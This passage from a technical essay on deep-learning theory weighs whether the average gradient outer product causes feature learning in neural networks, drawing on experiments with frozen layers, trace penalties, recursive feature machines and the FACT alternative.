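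The comparison shows that learning in the first layer helps on this task. It provides little evidence about the AGOP, because freezing a layer stops all changes to its weights, whatever their cause.

The frozen network still has an AGOP, W₀ᵀKW₀, where W₀ is the random first layer and K depends on the later layers. This AGOP may already have highlighted the glasses. A more direct experiment would multiply the photographs by a root of this matrix and retrain the later layers, with the first layer still frozen. If the test error then fell to that of the fully trained network, the AGOP would have made up for the lack of learning in the first layer. RFMs come close to this experiment, since a very wide network that trains only its output layer is a kernel machine.

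### Forcing the first layer to move

Speed Limited Optimization, the optimiser from *Feature learning as alignment* that moves each layer a preset distance at every step, updates the weights of layer ℓ by

W ← W − η C_ℓ ∇L / ‖∇L‖,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's weights, η is the learning rate and C_ℓ is the speed chosen for the layer, so each step has length ηC_ℓ. In practice the experimenters added a small constant to ‖∇L‖, so that the steps shrank near a minimum and the network could settle.

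In the test on the five-product target, the first layer had a speed of 500 and the later layers 0.002, and the correlation came close to 1. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units and trained for 600 steps. Its features stayed good when the scale of the first layer's starting weights varied by a factor of a thousand. With ordinary gradient descent, larger starting weights gave worse features, and the NFM deteriorated faster than the AGOP. A milder version, with speeds of 2.5 and 0.4, also raised the correlation and gave clearer features on 4,000 house-number photographs.

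The update rule does not use the AGOP. It moves the first layer far from its starting weights, which lets the layer learn and also makes the random initial part of the NFM negligible. This movement could produce both better features and a higher correlation between the NFM and the AGOP, without either causing the other.

A further explanation, from *Feature learning as alignment*, is that K may change slowly, or in only one direction, because the later layers learn so slowly, and this gives the first layer time to align with K. The settings make this plausible. At the largest starting scale the learning rate was 0.03, so each later layer could move at most 0.03 × 0.002 × 600 = 0.036 in the whole run. A 256-by-256 weight matrix with PyTorch's default starting weights has a norm of about 9. The later layers were therefore almost frozen, the reverse of the glasses experiment, and K could change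 appreciably only through changes in which ReLUs were active.

The version that gave the high speed to whichever layer had the lowest score reached a lower test error than ordinary gradient descent, but the two runs also used different learning rates (0.05 and 0.25). Giving the high speed to a random layer at each step would be a useful control. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from making every layer move rather than from raising the correlation.

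### Penalising the AGOP

Mallinar and colleagues intervened on the AGOP more directly, by penalising its trace during training. Weight decay on the first layer penalises tr(WᵀW), the trace of the NFM. If the NFM is proportional to a power of the AGOP, they reasoned, a penalty on tr(AGOP) should have a similar effect. They trained networks with 512 quadratic hidden units on 40 per cent of the addition table modulo 61, using plain stochastic gradient descent. Networks trained with either weight decay or the AGOP penalty reached 100 per cent test accuracy, after the delay typical of grokking, while networks trained with neither did not. They take this as further evidence that networks use the AGOP to learn features for modular arithmetic.

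Like GrokAlign, this penalty limits the network's total sensitivity without favouring the directions that solve the task. Mallinar and colleagues note that earlier work had used the penalty.

The two penalties also differ more than the argument implies. With s = ½, the exponent that Mallinar and colleagues use, the trace of the NFM is proportional to the sum of the square roots of the AGOP's eigenvalues. The eigenvalue pairs (4, 0) and (2, 2) have the same sum, but their square roots sum to 2 for the first pair and about 2.83 for the second. Weight decay would therefore penalise (2, 2) more than (4, 0), while the AGOP penalty would be the same for both.

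Moreover, the AGOP penalty depends only on the function the network computes. Doubling the first-layer weights of a quadratic network and dividing its output weights by four leaves the function and the penalty unchanged but makes the NFM four times as large. The simplest interpretation of the experiment is that less sensitive functions generalise better on this task. Weight decay and the AGOP penalty both favour such functions, and could do so without the ansatz.

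An experiment can't block the AGOP alone, because the AGOP is a property of the function and changing it changes the function too. It may be easier to interrupt the process that aligns the weights with the AGOP. Each weight change is a combination of the vectors pᵢ, which are the output's gradients with respect to Wxᵢ and also make up K. An experiment could replace these vectors with fixed random ones when updating one layer. If the layer still learned the right input directions but no longer matched the AGOP, learning would not depend on the match.

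### Giving the AGOP to a kernel machine

RFMs provide the best evidence for the causal claim. A kernel machine does not learn features by itself, but with the AGOP update it selects the relevant inputs of a parity, groks modular arithmetic and relies on shortcuts, as networks do. Between rounds, the AGOP update changes only the feature matrix M, so in an RFM the AGOP does cause feature learning. The features an RFM learns can also help a different predictor. The SVHN accuracy that Radhakrishnan and colleagues report comes from learning M with a Laplace kernel and then using it in the neural tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer.

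This makes the AGOP a possible mechanism for networks, but two systems can behave alike for different reasons. Some of the resemblance also came from a ridge penalty, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues added in the experiment on photographs with a star in the corner to slow the RFM down and watch its features change. Without the penalty, test accuracy reached 100 per cent within one round, so the AGOP update alone did not cause the delay that made this run look like grokking. The modular arithmetic experiments are better evidence because the delay there occurred without a ridge penalty.

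Feature matrices other than the AGOP produce the same behaviour. Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the AGOP with FACT and again saw grokking on addition modulo 61. With 25,000 examples of a four-input parity among 50 inputs, the FACT version also improved suddenly, as networks do. On modular addition, both versions reached 100 per cent test accuracy with circulant features, but they learned different feature matrices from the same training data. The behaviour alone therefore can't show which of the two matrices, if either, a network uses.

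Mallinar and colleagues also edited the AGOP while an RFM learned addition modulo 97. In each round, they copied M, replaced the copy's blocks with exactly circulant ones, and fitted a new kernel machine with the copy. This machine generalised earlier than the RFM and had a lower test loss, so the circulant structure evidently mattered rather than the exact AGOP. But each copy's circulant pattern came from a matrix that the AGOP update had produced, so the update still found the pattern.

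Boix-Adsera and colleagues argue that the AGOP update works because it approximates the FACT update. If they are right, the deeper cause is fitting the data while keeping the weights small. That can't be the whole explanation for networks, because the small GPT trained on Shakespeare developed the correlation without weight decay.

### What moves the weights

The rule for gradient descent shows what changes the NFM. Under gradient flow with squared error, dW/dt = Σᵢ rᵢpᵢxᵢᵀ, where rᵢ is the residual at example i. Since Wᵀpᵢ = ∇f(xᵢ), the product rule gives

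d(WᵀW)/dt = Σᵢ rᵢ (∇f(xᵢ)xᵢᵀ + xᵢ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ).

Each term in the equation contains one gradient, one input and one residual, and the labels enter through the residual. The AGOP contains two gradients and no residual, so the loss and the labels affect it only through the learned function. Gradient descent never computes the AGOP, and the equation has no term that moves the NFM toward the AGOP.

For instance, suppose that a two-layer linear network with one output currently computes x₁, that the target is x₁ + x₂, and that the inputs are uncorrelated with mean square 1. The AGOP is diag(1, 0), so the output doesn't respond to x₂ at all. The average residual term is

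[0 1; 0 0] + [0 0; 1 0] = [0 1; 1 0],

where a semicolon separates the rows. The first layer starts to amplify (1, 1) more and (1, −1) less, and x₂ enters the network's output. An RFM with M = diag(1, 0) could never recover x₂. In practice an RFM avoids this trap by starting from the identity, but the example shows that gradient descent can strengthen a direction to which the output is not yet sensitive.

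The AGOP's absence from the update rule does not rule out the causal claim, because training can bring about a relation without computing it. For example, gradient flow keeps balanced linear layers balanced, although no step measures the balance. But in linear networks this balance explains the ansatz, and the AGOP adds nothing to the explanation.

### What the ansatz can predict

Another objection is that the weights appear on both sides of the ansatz, since AGOP = WᵀKW, so the two sides could agree because they share W. The experiments with scrambled eigenvectors showed that the shared W doesn't account for all of the measured agreement. But even perfect agreement wouldn't determine which input directions a layer has learned.

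In the balanced linear network with W₁ = W₂ = diag(2, 1), replacing W₁ with W₁Q, where Q is any rotation of the input, changes the first-layer NFM to Qᵀdiag(4, 1)Q and the AGOP to Qᵀdiag(16, 1)Q, so the NFM is still exactly the square root of the AGOP. If the target is (4x₁, x₂), a 45-degree rotation makes the network amplify the wrong directions and predict badly, even though the ansatz still holds exactly. The right rotation has to come from the data and the loss. In nonlinear networks K also depends on the input directions, so whether the ansatz holds is less independent of which directions the network amplifies, but a match between the two matrices still doesn't show that the features are right.

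The ansatz does make a prediction about the weights. Many sets of weights compute the same function, and the ansatz predicts that training will reach only a particular subset of them. The trained function alone does not determine whether this prediction holds, and the counterexamples show that it can fail. Comparing K directly with WWᵀ tests the prediction without having W on both sides. Boix-Adsera and colleagues include this comparison for their image networks, along with an exact counterpart of FACT for WWᵀ at convergence.

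Predicting which features a network will learn is harder. The closest result to such a prediction is the match between RFMs and networks on face photographs, because the RFM's AGOP came from a predictor that did not use the network. But those directions may be easy to find. Neural low-degree filtering makes a competing prediction. Comparing both predictions with the order in which a network learns its features would be more informative than measuring another correlation at the end of training.

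### How the originators' position has changed

Much of the re-examination has come from the people who proposed the ansatz. Beaglehole, a joint first author of the 2022 paper, was also the first author of *Feature learning as alignment*, which explains the correlation through the dynamics of gradient descent but still uses it as a measure of successful feature learning. The 2022 paper also makes a weaker claim alongside the one about mechanism. Radhakrishnan and colleagues observe that random starting weights disturb both the proportionality and the quality of the features, and argue from this that the ansatz gives "a precise characterization of feature learning". That characterisation could be accurate even if the gradient outer product does not cause feature learning.

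In 2024, Mallinar, Belkin and colleagues presented grokking in RFMs as more evidence that the AGOP is a key mechanism in networks. In the 2025 FACT paper, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, again including Mallinar and Belkin, call the ansatz a conjectured mechanism and look for a replacement derived from first principles. They also argue that their derivation gives the ansatz a firmer foundation and explains why it usually holds. They do not present FACT as an account of how features develop, and they call for a quantity that would match the weights more steadily during training.

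In 2025 and 2026, other researchers, including Tansley and colleagues and Nyström, mostly studied when the relation holds. Kumar's experiments with Muon bear more directly on causation, because the relevant directions were much clearer in the AGOP than in the weights.
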